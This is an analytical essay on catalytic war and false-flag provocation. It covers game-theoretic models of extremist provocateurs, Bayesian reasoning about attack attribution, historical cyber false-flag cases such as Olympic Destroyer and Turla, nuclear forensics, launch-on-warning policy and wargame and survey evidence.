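As an invented example, let μ = 2 and d = 6, and let each leader's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A leader with a cost below 2 is always aggressive, and one with a cost above 6 is always peaceful. Those in between do whatever they expect the other side to do. With no third party, each leader has a one in three chance of being aggressive in equilibrium. A leader whose cost is 4 stays peaceful, because the advantage of aggression is 2 − 4 + 4/3, or about −0.7.

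Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who knows A's cost but not B's. He wants A to be aggressive but B to stay peaceful. He can only make a public provocation, which does no damage in the basic version. If A is firmly peaceful or already aggressive, provoking B would only make B more hostile, so the extremist keeps quiet. He acts when A is wavering, which in this example is when A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4.

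B knows how the extremist chooses his moments. When a provocation comes, B concludes that A is about to turn aggressive, and B does the same unless its own cost is above 6. The chance that B will be aggressive is then 60 per cent. For a leader A whose cost is 4, the advantage of aggression rises to 2 − 4 + 2.4, or 0.4, so A turns aggressive, as B expected. Across all possible pairs of leaders, the extremist raises the chance that both are aggressive from 11 to about 18 per cent. A small part of the increase comes from cases with no provocation. If the extremist stays quiet, B can infer that A is not one of the waverers, who would have been peaceful if left alone, so B becomes slightly more suspicious.

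Both leaders would be better off ignoring the extremist, but they have trouble agreeing to do so. An appeal for calm doesn't reveal a leader's intentions, since even a leader who plans to attack wants the other side to be peaceful. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran.

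Everyone in the model knows who the extremist is and what he wants, so the second claim in the chain, that the victim blames its rival, is not strictly necessary. B can know that A had nothing to do with the provocation and still expect A to turn aggressive because of it. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 2008 Mumbai attack, after which Indian officials distinguished Pakistan's civilian government, which they believed was not involved, from its intelligence service, the ISI. Baliga and Sjöström think a provoker has even more power when outsiders cannot tell its acts from those of the country's leaders.

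The crisis that followed the December 2001 attack on India's Parliament by militants suggests what a third party might gain from provoking a conflict. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which took pressure off extremists whom Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, supported. An attack that the ISI ordered would be proxy war, though, not a catalytic provocation.

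The model fits Kahn's provoker less well, because that provoker wants both sides to fight. If a provoker gained from aggression by either side, it would provoke them whatever it knew about A, and B would learn nothing about A from the provocation. Provocation that required a large sacrifice might restore the effect, since a provoker would not make that sacrifice if it had no chance of working. Baliga and Sjöström show that their result survives if the provoker loses something by provoking, so long as the loss is not too large. They leave out punishment, but one can treat expected punishment as part of that loss, and a provoker with much to lose would then still hold back.

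Their extremist is also powerless when aggression makes the other side back down instead of hitting back. They contrast the spiral of fear before the First World War with the lack of deterrence that emboldened Hitler before the Second, and note that people disagreed throughout the Cold War about how the Soviet Union would react to toughness. An extremist who doesn't know A's intentions also risks the result he least wants, in which B becomes aggressive while A stays peaceful. He has more reason to try when tension is already high, which agrees with Kahn's view that a crisis is the dangerous time.

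### Wrecking a peace

Extremists can also exploit distrust when relations are improving. Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) models a government negotiating with moderates on the other side while extremists on that side try to stop the deal. The government doesn't know whether the moderates will keep their promises. It can see whether an attack takes place but can't easily tell how hard the moderates tried to prevent it.

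An attack is therefore most damaging when the government believes the moderates are strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government starts out 60 per cent confident that the moderates are trustworthy. If they are strong, an attack might have a 20 per cent chance of getting through when they are trying to stop it and an 80 per cent chance when they are not. After an attack gets through, the government's confidence should fall to about 27 per cent. If the moderates are weak, the two chances might be 70 and 80 per cent, and confidence would fall only to about 57 per cent. A government that needs to be at least half sure before it signs would refuse to sign with the strong moderates but would sign with the weak ones.

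Kydd and Walter applied this to the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s. In 1993 and 1994, many Israelis doubted that the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, could control Hamas, and the group's attacks did not stop the negotiations. In January 1996 Arafat won a Palestinian election with 88 per cent of the vote. Hamas began a new series of bombings the next month, Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and in May the Labor government lost power to the more hawkish Likud.

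Another possible explanation is that Hamas wanted revenge after Israel killed its best-known bomb-maker that January. Revenge would explain the timing but not the stronger effect on Israeli opinion. The 1996 bombings were also much deadlier than the earlier ones, which might explain that effect even if Israelis' view of Arafat had not changed.

As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the victim can know exactly who attacked, but it may mistake the moderates' failure to stop the attack for bad faith. An Indian government is in a similar position after an attack by militants based in Pakistan. If Pakistan's leaders seem firmly in control, India has more reason to think they allowed the attack, even when the militants acted alone.

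Many spoilers, however, would be content if the talks collapsed without a war. They also act when relations between rivals are improving, rather than waiting for a crisis as another provoker might. In 1979 Iranian radicals seized American hostages in Tehran three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, met the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Kydd and Walter argue that the radicals acted because they feared the two countries might reconcile.

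## How the victim decides whom to blame

Most of the provokers Kahn imagined need to hide their role. Their plans depend on the victim blaming its rival, which is the second claim in the chain, and believing this long enough to act on it. Hamas, by contrast, could claim its bombings openly and still damage the peace talks.

Attribution rarely ends in certainty. A government starts with a suspicion based on its history with the rival and any current crisis, then adjusts it as evidence arrives. Some of that evidence concerns motive; some is technical, such as debris, computer code or the route an attack took through a network; and some is secret, such as an intercepted message or an informant's report. A provoker can fake some kinds of evidence far more easily than others.

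### What a clue is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a clue should move the victim. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue if the rival did it) / P(clue if a third party did it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim of an unexplained attack sees a 0.6 probability that its rival did it and a 0.4 probability that a third party did. The odds that the rival is guilty are 1.5 to 1. Investigators then trace the attack to computers in the rival's country. They would find this with probability 0.7 if the rival were guilty and 0.5 if a third party were, since anyone wanting to hide might route an attack that way. The finding multiplies the odds by 1.4 (0.7 / 0.5), to 2.1 to 1, which raises the probability that the rival is guilty only to about 0.68.

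Suppose the victim finds something hard to forge, such as a recording of the rival's commanders giving the order. The probability of finding it might be 0.7 if the rival is guilty and 0.05 if not. The odds that the rival is guilty then rise by a factor of 14, to 21 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95.

The two clues are equally likely to turn up if the rival is guilty. They differ only in how likely they are to turn up if the rival is innocent, which is very hard for investigators to estimate because it depends on what an unknown party is able and willing to fake. That likelihood also changes with technology. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the difficulty of attribution among the features of cyber conflict that AI may affect.

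| Suspicion before | What investigators find | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | The clue that is easy to forge | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | The clue that is hard to forge | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | No sign of the easy clue, after a proper search | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | No sign of the hard clue, after a proper search | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | The clue that is easy to forge | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | The clue that is easy to forge | 0.38 |

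In a crisis, the victim may already be 90 per cent sure that its rival is responsible. If a weak technical clue raises that to 93 per cent, officials might tell their president that they are 93 per cent sure and have technical evidence. Both statements would be true, but the evidence would have added only three percentage points.

Finding nothing can also be informative. A government with good sources inside the rival's command should become less suspicious of the rival if those sources heard no order to attack. This inference holds only if the sources would probably have heard such an order, and a government in a hurry may not have had time to ask them.

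The rival's general wish to harm the victim is already part of the victim's starting suspicion, so counting it again as motive would exaggerate the case against the rival. A better test is whether the rival would plausibly attack in this way. In Kahn's example, the victim loses two cities. A rival that wanted a nuclear war would have good reason to aim at the victim's bombers and missiles first. If the victim thinks the probability that an attack would hit only two cities is 0.05 for the rival and 0.5 for a provoker, its suspicion of the rival should fall from 0.6 to 0.13. But the rival might be counting on this reasoning. If the victim raises the 0.05 to 0.25 to allow for that, its suspicion falls only to 0.43.

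Secret intelligence is usually hard to forge because a provoker would have to know which telephone or official the victim is listening to. If the provoker does know, that source is the best place to plant a lie, because the victim will trust it as much as a genuine recording when it deserves no more trust than an internet route, which can be faked.

### Forgetting about forgery

A victim that finds the easy clue and assumes that nobody would fake it puts the probability of finding that clue when the suspect is innocent at 0.05, when it is actually 0.5. The victim ends up 95 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt when it should be 68 per cent sure. If it retaliates, it has almost a one in three chance of punishing an innocent country, but it believes the chance is about one in 22.

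Collecting more clues of the same kind can make this worse. If investigators find three and treat each as independent and impossible to fake, they will put the odds that the rival did it above 4,000 to 1. But a provoker who planted one clue would probably have planted all three. If the probability of finding all three is 0.7 when the rival is responsible and 0.5 when a provoker is, together they are no stronger evidence than one, and suspicion of the rival should still be 0.68.

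Evidence that points clearly to the rival can also be a reason to doubt that the rival did it. For example, a careful rival might leave its best-known signature on one attack in five, while a provoker trying to frame it would leave that signature on one in two. If the victim initially puts the probability that the rival is responsible at 0.6, finding the signature should lower it to 0.38. But if the victim always reasons this way, the rival can attack under its own signature and claim it was framed.

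### How one suspect gives cover to the rest

In the example so far, the chance that each suspect would attack is fixed, but real suspects decide whether to attack partly by guessing whom the victim will blame. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, mainly with cyberattacks in mind.

The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. It gains x from attacking, an amount only it knows, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for everything it has learned about the incident. The signal can indicate an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or point to the wrong culprit (misidentification).

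The defender next chooses whom to punish, if anyone. Punishing a guilty suspect is worth y to it, and punishing an innocent suspect is worth y − 1, which is a loss. It therefore retaliates against a suspect only if it thinks the chance of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is a quarter, it must be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker attacks only if x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation.

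The victim's decisions about whom to blame link the attackers even if they never deal with each other. Suppose the victim detects a signal that an attack by either of two suspects would be equally likely to produce. If both attack at the same rate, each gets half the suspicion. If one attacks nine times as often as the other, it gets 90 per cent and the quieter one gets 10 per cent. The quieter suspect then runs less risk of being blamed, so it attacks more. Baliga and colleagues show that when any attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before, because they can "hide behind" it. The process settles at a single equilibrium because suspicion is relative, so the attackers cannot all become less suspect at once.

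The model offers a mechanism for Kahn's 1962 remark about the obvious suspect. In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate others. Other things being equal, the imitator prefers a country that is aggressive and easy to imitate, as Kahn might have expected. It also prefers one whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. If a country's real attacks nearly always carry its mark, the mark is convincing evidence, so a good copy of it will also be convincing.

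In the model, no attacker cares whether another gets punished, so misplaced blame helps an attacker only by letting it escape punishment itself. The catalytic provoker Kahn had in mind attacks solely to get the wrong country punished, which gives it a further reason to imitate the obvious suspect.

The defender in the model is harder to fool than many governments. It knows how often each country attacks and how often the imitator forges, and it discounts the evidence accordingly, so a disguise loses value as attackers use it more. China's case may be an example. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, an intrusion into government and commercial networks around the world, to China, but could not rule out another state operating from there. The earlier Titan Rain intrusions into American systems left similar doubts because rogue Chinese civilians were another possibility, according to Kellogg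 Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*. Such doubts protect China when it is guilty, and Baliga and colleagues think that worry about false flags helps explain why the United States seemed so reluctant to retaliate.

This caution develops where forgery is common. Nobody has yet staged a nuclear explosion to look like a rival's attack, so the first government to face one would have no earlier forgeries to learn from.

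### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues found that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. They also found that some improvements always strengthen it, including reducing false alarms and detecting more of the attacks whose attackers the defender can identify correctly.

In one of their examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked, and at first it misses a third of the attacks by either country. Two kinds of warning matter, A and B. Every Israeli attack that Iran notices produces warning A. The Saudi attacks it notices produce A half the time and B half the time, so after warning B Iran can be certain that Saudi Arabia attacked. Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50 per cent, so after warning A there is a 76 per cent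 chance that Israel attacked, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they show up as warning B. The consequences follow in order:

1. Warning B now means Saudi Arabia with a probability of only 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating after it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer faces punishment and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the A warnings now come from Saudi attacks. The probability that A means Israel falls to 62 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating after that warning as well.
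4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran detects more attacks than it did before but deters nobody. By the same logic, a defender may do better to miss an attack than to detect it and blame the wrong party.

In another example, with only one possible attacker, American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. Finding the code is very good evidence, but not finding it gives the analysts more reason to think the alarm was false, just as the failed search for the hard clue lowered suspicion in the table above. The United States becomes less willing to retaliate after an alarm without the code, so North Korea attacks at one opportunity in three instead of one in four.

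These examples show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is. They also depend on the attackers knowing something about what the defender can detect. In the Iranian example, the defender's confusion invites more attacks, but it also stops the defender from punishing anyone. A provoker trying to start a catalytic war would therefore fail, because it needs the victim to confidently blame the wrong party and retaliate.

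### Four misleading cyberattacks

Governments and companies have a lot of experience attributing cyberattacks, and in several cases the first suspicion was wrong or the attacker had tried to mislead investigators.

| Attack | Early or apparent culprit | Later finding | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, February 1998 | Possibly Iraq | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli one | About three weeks |
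| TV5Monde, April 2015 | Supporters of Islamic State | Russian military intelligence | Two months to a new main lead, ten years to a formal accusation |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | North Korea, China or Russia, depending on the analyst | Russian military intelligence | 16 days to an anonymous accusation, 32 months to criminal charges |
| Turla's use of Iranian tools, disclosed October 2019 | Iran | Hackers linked to Russia | Disclosed after a two-year investigation |

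Solar Sunrise was the American name for a series of intrusions into unclassified military computers from 1 to 26 February 1998. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors. According to the National Security Archive (2023), investigators found that the intruders had gone through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. This was a weak clue, since anyone could have used the same provider, but it came during the standoff with Iraq. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

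It is unclear how firmly officials believed that Iraq was behind the intrusions. Baliga and colleagues write that the investigation at first attributed them to Iraq and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The declassified documents show less certainty, with officials asking whether Iraq was responsible. Hamre said later, in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, that after about a week they thought it was probably hackers but could not be sure. The teenagers responsible had no plan to frame Iraq. If the United States had bombed Iraq because of them, it would still have been a catalytic effect in Ayson's sense, even without forged evidence.

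On 8 April 2015, hackers posing as Islamic State supporters took the French television network TV5Monde's channels off air and posted material on its social media accounts protesting against French military action in Iraq. SecurityWeek reported that the network needed 18 hours to resume full operations and that the authorities described the attack as a likely "terrorist act". By June, a judicial source said that Islamist militants were no longer the main lead and that investigators leaned towards Russian hackers, according to The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015). France formally blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, only in April 2025, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

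The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* treats the attack as a false flag that misled the French authorities. It would have been of little use for starting a war, because France was already fighting the group that was blamed. The ten-year gap before France publicly named the attacker also shows that a government may have a good idea who attacked it long before it says so. That delay matters if an innocent country is waiting to be cleared.

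Olympic Destroyer comes closer to a false flag between rivals. This malicious software disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Within days, different research teams had attributed it to Russia, China and North Korea. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) noted that the software's mixture of similarities to other hackers' code might be a false flag.

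Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes how the company's own researchers nearly settled on the wrong culprit. They found a trace in the software that matched earlier work by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and matched nothing else in their records, so they first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. But the motive and some of the methods did not fit, so they checked the trace by hand against the code and found that someone had forged it. In the terms of the Bayes example, they had mistaken a forgeable clue for an unforgeable one.

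Anonymous American officials had already blamed the GRU, according to a report relayed on 25 February by SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). Outsiders could not check the intelligence behind that claim. In October 2020, the United States charged six GRU officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) connects the attack to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag, which implies that the motive was revenge on the Games. Nothing in the public record suggests that Russia wanted the two Koreas to fight, so the attack lacks the intent required for a catalytic provocation, although someone who did want that could have used the same disguise.

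Turla is a hacking group that Estonian and Czech authorities link to Russia's security service, the FSB. In an espionage operation, it broke into the systems of an Iranian hacking group and took over some of that group's tools and access. The disguise was unusually good because much of it was genuine. A British intelligence official said in The Moscow Times' *Hacking the Hackers* (2019) that the aim was to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them", in other words as Kahn's obvious suspect.

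Britain had described Turla using two of the tools in advisories in late 2017 and early 2018. Analysts later concluded that Iranians had very likely written these tools, according to the NSA (2019), the American signals intelligence agency. On some computers, a tool that Turla later used seems to have been installed from an address linked to the Iranians. An investigator could therefore correctly identify who made the tool, and even who first broke in, but still be wrong about who stole the documents. British officials said they knew of no public incident that anyone had wrongly blamed on Iran as a result.

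### The deceptions nobody has exposed

All four of these cases ended with a correction, and none led to retaliation against the wrong country, as far as the public record shows. But a deception that nobody has seen through would be missing from any list of known cases, as would a catalytic war that worked perfectly, so these four cases don't show that investigators usually identify the right culprit eventually.

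Three of the four cases involved a deliberate disguise. If investigators expose three in four such deceptions, these cases suggest that about one more remains hidden, compared with about nine more if investigators expose one in four. The known cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth. They probably also make correction look faster than it is, because they leave out wrong attributions that still stand after twenty years.

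Officials' confidence that they can identify attackers isn't conclusive either. When Britain revealed Turla's operation, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) promised in *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* that hackers who mask their identity would "ultimately" be found out. But the NCSC cannot know about hackers who hid their identity successfully. As Edwards (2017) pointed out, governments also have a reason to exaggerate their skill at attribution, since the claim may deter attackers whether or not it is true.

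It might be harder to hide who was behind a provocation serious enough to start a war. It would attract far more investigators than a disrupted sports event, and the accused country would have a strong incentive to find the real culprit. That improves the chance of eventually identifying the culprit, but it helps much less if the victim is deciding within days whether to strike.

### Tracing a nuclear explosion

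Some of the evidence from a nuclear attack is physical and very hard to fake. A massive missile strike is easy to attribute, as Edwards noted, but a bomb in a shipping container or a missile from an unidentified submarine is harder. Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material, or of the signals and debris from an explosion, to work out where the material came from and how the device was designed. According to the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), one benefit of forensics is that it might prevent a mistaken attribution that could lead to war "against the wrong party".

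A good match could greatly change the victim's beliefs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that debris matching the rival's plutonium has a probability of 0.9 if the rival attacked and 0.02 if a third party did, because a third party would have had to steal or buy the material. A match would raise suspicion of the rival from 0.6 to about 0.99. If the debris matched a third country's plutonium, suspicion of the rival would fall sharply. Using its own nuclear material therefore raises q, the chance of identification, in the provoker's calculation.

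Nuclear forensics traces where the material came from, not who used it, so a stolen weapon could still mislead investigators. They also need to compare the debris with known material, and in 2021 American scientists were still adding to their databases and archives of nuclear material. The National Academies report did not assess intelligence and police work, which it said might matter as much as forensics or more.

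The National Academies found that the American programme had improved since 2010 but was under-resourced in most areas and would decline without steadier support from the White House and Congress. The programme also concentrated on attacks inside the United States, but an explosion in an allied country could draw the Americans into a war just as surely. They would need to know who was responsible before helping the ally to retaliate.

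The time needed for analysis is the most serious limit for a government under pressure to strike. According to the earlier 2010 National Academies report, information began to arrive almost immediately after a simulated explosion in exercises, but the full analysis had to wait for samples to reach the laboratories. The analysis took longer than officials wanted, even though the laboratories had advance notice and fairly good data. After a real attack, they would have no notice, and someone would first have to collect the samples from a radioactive city.

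## What turns a wrong accusation into war

A government that blames the wrong country for an attack still has to decide whether to strike that country. It might strike because it fears a second, larger attack is on its way, or because it wants to punish the country it blames. A government that fears another attack may think it has only minutes to act, which is too little time to analyze the nuclear debris. One that wants to punish can take weeks, so the analysis could correct its mistake before it strikes.

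### Schelling on accidents and decisions

Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Harvard, complained in 1960 that novelists had done more than analysts to explain in print how an accidental war might start. In his summary of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples and a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv. Egypt then bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia. Schelling thought incidents like these were easy to imagine, but that it was much harder to trace how they would lead to war.

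Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident, a false alarm or third-party mischief can only prompt somebody to decide on war, so he wanted governments to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. He thought deterrence could work even on a panicky decision, but it is harder then. A government normally compares starting a war with staying at peace, but after an unexplained explosion it may compare starting a war with suffering a worse one that it thinks is about to begin.

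A small calculation captures the reasoning. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival is about to attack. If it strikes first, it suffers damage F from whatever weapons the rival has left. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers S. If it waits and no attack comes, it suffers nothing more. Striking first looks better when

p > F / S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government's loss from being struck first, S, is 100. If each side could destroy most of the other's weapons on the ground, the government's loss from striking first, F, might be 40, and it would strike once it put the chance of attack above 40 per cent. If both sides have survivable forces, striking first hardly reduces the retaliation, so F might be 95 and the government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming.

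The victim in the last section's example was 68 per cent sure of its rival's guilt after finding an easily forged clue. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a guilty rival would follow up, and a 0.1 probability that an innocent one would attack out of fear. Then p is about 0.51. The victim strikes if the forces on both sides are vulnerable and waits if they are survivable. With survivable forces, it would wait even if it were certain of the rival's guilt, because p would be only 0.7.

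The figure of 0.1 also depends on the victim's own forces. If the victim is nervous and its bombers are vulnerable, its rival has more reason to strike first, and the victim knows this. Schelling therefore valued survivable forces because their owner can wait, and the other side, knowing this, can wait too. By the same reasoning, weapons that are good at destroying the enemy's missiles can be dangerous to own. The threat of a first strike with them gives a frightened enemy no reason to hold back and may lead him to attack sooner.

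Schelling found it hard to imagine mischief leading to full-scale war unless there was a large advantage in striking first. His argument is strong for wars started out of fear, but it leaves out punishment. A government whose submarines are perfectly safe from attack can still retaliate against an innocent country two weeks later, after a calm discussion, if it still believes the accusation.

### Prone to accidents, or prone to war

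Schelling also distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. His example was airborne alert, the practice of keeping some nuclear bombers in the air. Critics said it made accidents more likely. Schelling accepted this for the sake of argument, but pointed out that bombers in the air are safe from a surprise attack on their bases, so the country that owns them has less reason to react hastily to an ambiguous sign of attack.

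In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Both crashes scattered plutonium, but neither brought the superpowers close to war, so the critics were right about the accidents. However, the Thule bomber was monitoring the base's early-warning radar. If it had hit the radar, American commanders would have lost contact with the bomber and the radar at once, as they might in a real attack. Some accidents look much more like the start of a war than others, and a provoker would imitate one of those.

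Spending on better radar or stronger missile silos helps a country retaliate. But after a false alarm, a country that relies on radar must either fire on evidence that may be wrong or risk losing its weapons, while one with strong enough silos can wait.

### Slow systems, and the option of a fast one

Kahn thought the way countries would organise their forces was a more important objection to catalytic war than the risk to the provoker. He predicted in Daedalus that the superpowers would probably adopt slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. This would make it much harder for a third party to start a war than people often imagined, though Kahn did not think it impossible for one that was determined and capable enough.

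This was a forecast, and in the same essay Kahn wrote that almost all authorities at the time saw great advantages in striking first. He also described how one side's precautions might weaken the restraints on war. A country that receives an ambiguous warning might disperse its bombers and relax some of the legal and physical safeguards on its weapons. The other side mistakes these preparations for aggression and makes its own, which seem to confirm the first side's suspicion. A provoker could start this sequence with a much smaller attack than it would need to trigger a nuclear strike directly.

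The forecast was about half right. The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and both superpowers eventually kept many of their warheads at sea, where a surprise attack could not easily destroy them. But the United States also adopted the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. This option has been part of American strategy since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

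Launching missiles before an incoming attack lands leaves little time to catch a mistake. The radars built in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. A 1975 study found that the Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. With the radars alone, that would have left roughly eight minutes for officials to check the warning, reach the president and get a decision. Satellites that could detect launches added some time. Unlike bombers, the missiles could not be called back.

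Some of the strongest criticism of launching on warning came from inside the US government. In 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House national security staff, wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. That November the North American air defence command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, criticised the quick-launch posture, but neither changed it in office. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar policy.

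There was also a serious argument for launch on warning. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, thought that its possibility would make attacking the American silos look risky and unattractive. The Reagan administration's policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do, without relying irrevocably on launch on warning. That uncertainty may well discourage a planned attack, but after a provocation it gives an innocent rival another reason to fear that the victim is about to fire.

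Launch on warning would not help most provokers much. One bomb in a city, or two missiles from an unidentified submarine, would kill enormous numbers of people but leave hundreds of missile silos intact, so the government would have no reason to fire its missiles quickly to save them. To exploit the policy directly, a provoker would have to imitate a large attack, probably by feeding false data into the warning system. A single explosion could still help indirectly by making officials more likely to believe the next alarm.

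### Entangled systems and suspicion in a crisis

A provoker has another way to threaten a victim's nuclear forces without firing nuclear weapons. Some satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which strategists call entanglement. Suppose two rivals are fighting a limited conventional war and a third party disables one side's satellite of this kind. That side might see the loss as the first step of an attack on its nuclear weapons, even if the satellite was also directing ordinary air strikes.

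*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes a scenario in which a third party makes a false-flag cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system, and the state mistakes it for preparation for a pre-emptive strike. Johnson argues that this kind of error would be more likely during a conventional war, which shortens the time for decisions and encourages each side to read the other's reactions as unprovoked hostility. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

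An attack of this kind raises both p and S in the calculation above. The victim thinks a nuclear strike is more likely. It also expects to suffer more if it waits, because it may lose the ability to retaliate. Whether leaders would respond by striking first depends partly on psychology, and experiments offer some evidence on that.

### What wargames found about fear

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame run 115 times with 580 players. Most were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. They told the first group that they had a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and probably prevent a launch, the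 second that the neighbour could do the same to them, the third both, and the fourth neither.

In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a disputed region. A third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In that scenario, 81 per cent of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

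| Team's position | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Could disable the rival's command system, had no such weakness itself | 21% |
| Could disable the rival's system and had the same weakness | 11% |
| Had only the weakness | 0% |
| Had neither | 0% |

None of the teams with only the weakness struck pre-emptively, though the risk that waiting might cost them their ability to retaliate should have pushed them to. About 60 per cent of those players in the first scenario, and 48 per cent in the second, said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that did use nuclear weapons all had a way to disable the enemy, so confidence seems to have led to more harm in these games than fear did. This fits Schelling's view that war is most likely where striking first seems advantageous.

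The weakness had another effect, which matters more for a third party. Several teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders. To make its threat to retaliate more believable, one team told its commanders to launch if the neighbour either used nuclear weapons or succeeded in attacking the command system. Under orders like these, a third party that broke into the system could set off a nuclear strike without deceiving the head of government.

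The teams in these games always knew who their adversary was. The scenario had one neighbour, which had openly seized territory, and no third party. The teams also played against a written script instead of a live opponent, so their caution or aggression could not affect the other side. The results are therefore evidence about whether frightened people pre-empt, but only indirect evidence about whether they would do so against a country that had done nothing.

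### Who wants to retaliate for a cyberattack

Survey experiments deal more directly with punishment. In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported that the American public was less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, according to the summary in *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023). Slides by Schneider, published by the research firm NSI (2018), describe an experiment of this type. It measured support for retaliatory air strikes after nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, which varied the means (a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) and the result (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

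This design separates the method of attack from the harm it does. It does not vary how sure the government is of who attacked, so it cannot show whether doubt would restrain people. Still, the finding is a problem for a provoker, because cyberattacks are among the easiest attacks to disguise but the public seems less inclined to go to war over them. A bomb would provoke more anger but leave physical evidence.

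Other surveys also found restraint, with exceptions. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an experiment in which 800 online respondents faced a cyber crisis. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted to go further. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that support for retaliation rose when people died and when Republicans and Democrats agreed on who was responsible. A provoker would therefore do better with an accusation that Republicans and Democrats both found easy to believe.

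### Experiments with an uncertain attacker

A few experiments have included uncertainty about who the attacker was. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, showed 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked them to choose one from each. In a typical pair, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence might indicate with 70 per cent certainty that China had attacked the United States, or with 40 per cent certainty that Britain had. The form of retaliation and the risk of escalation also varied.

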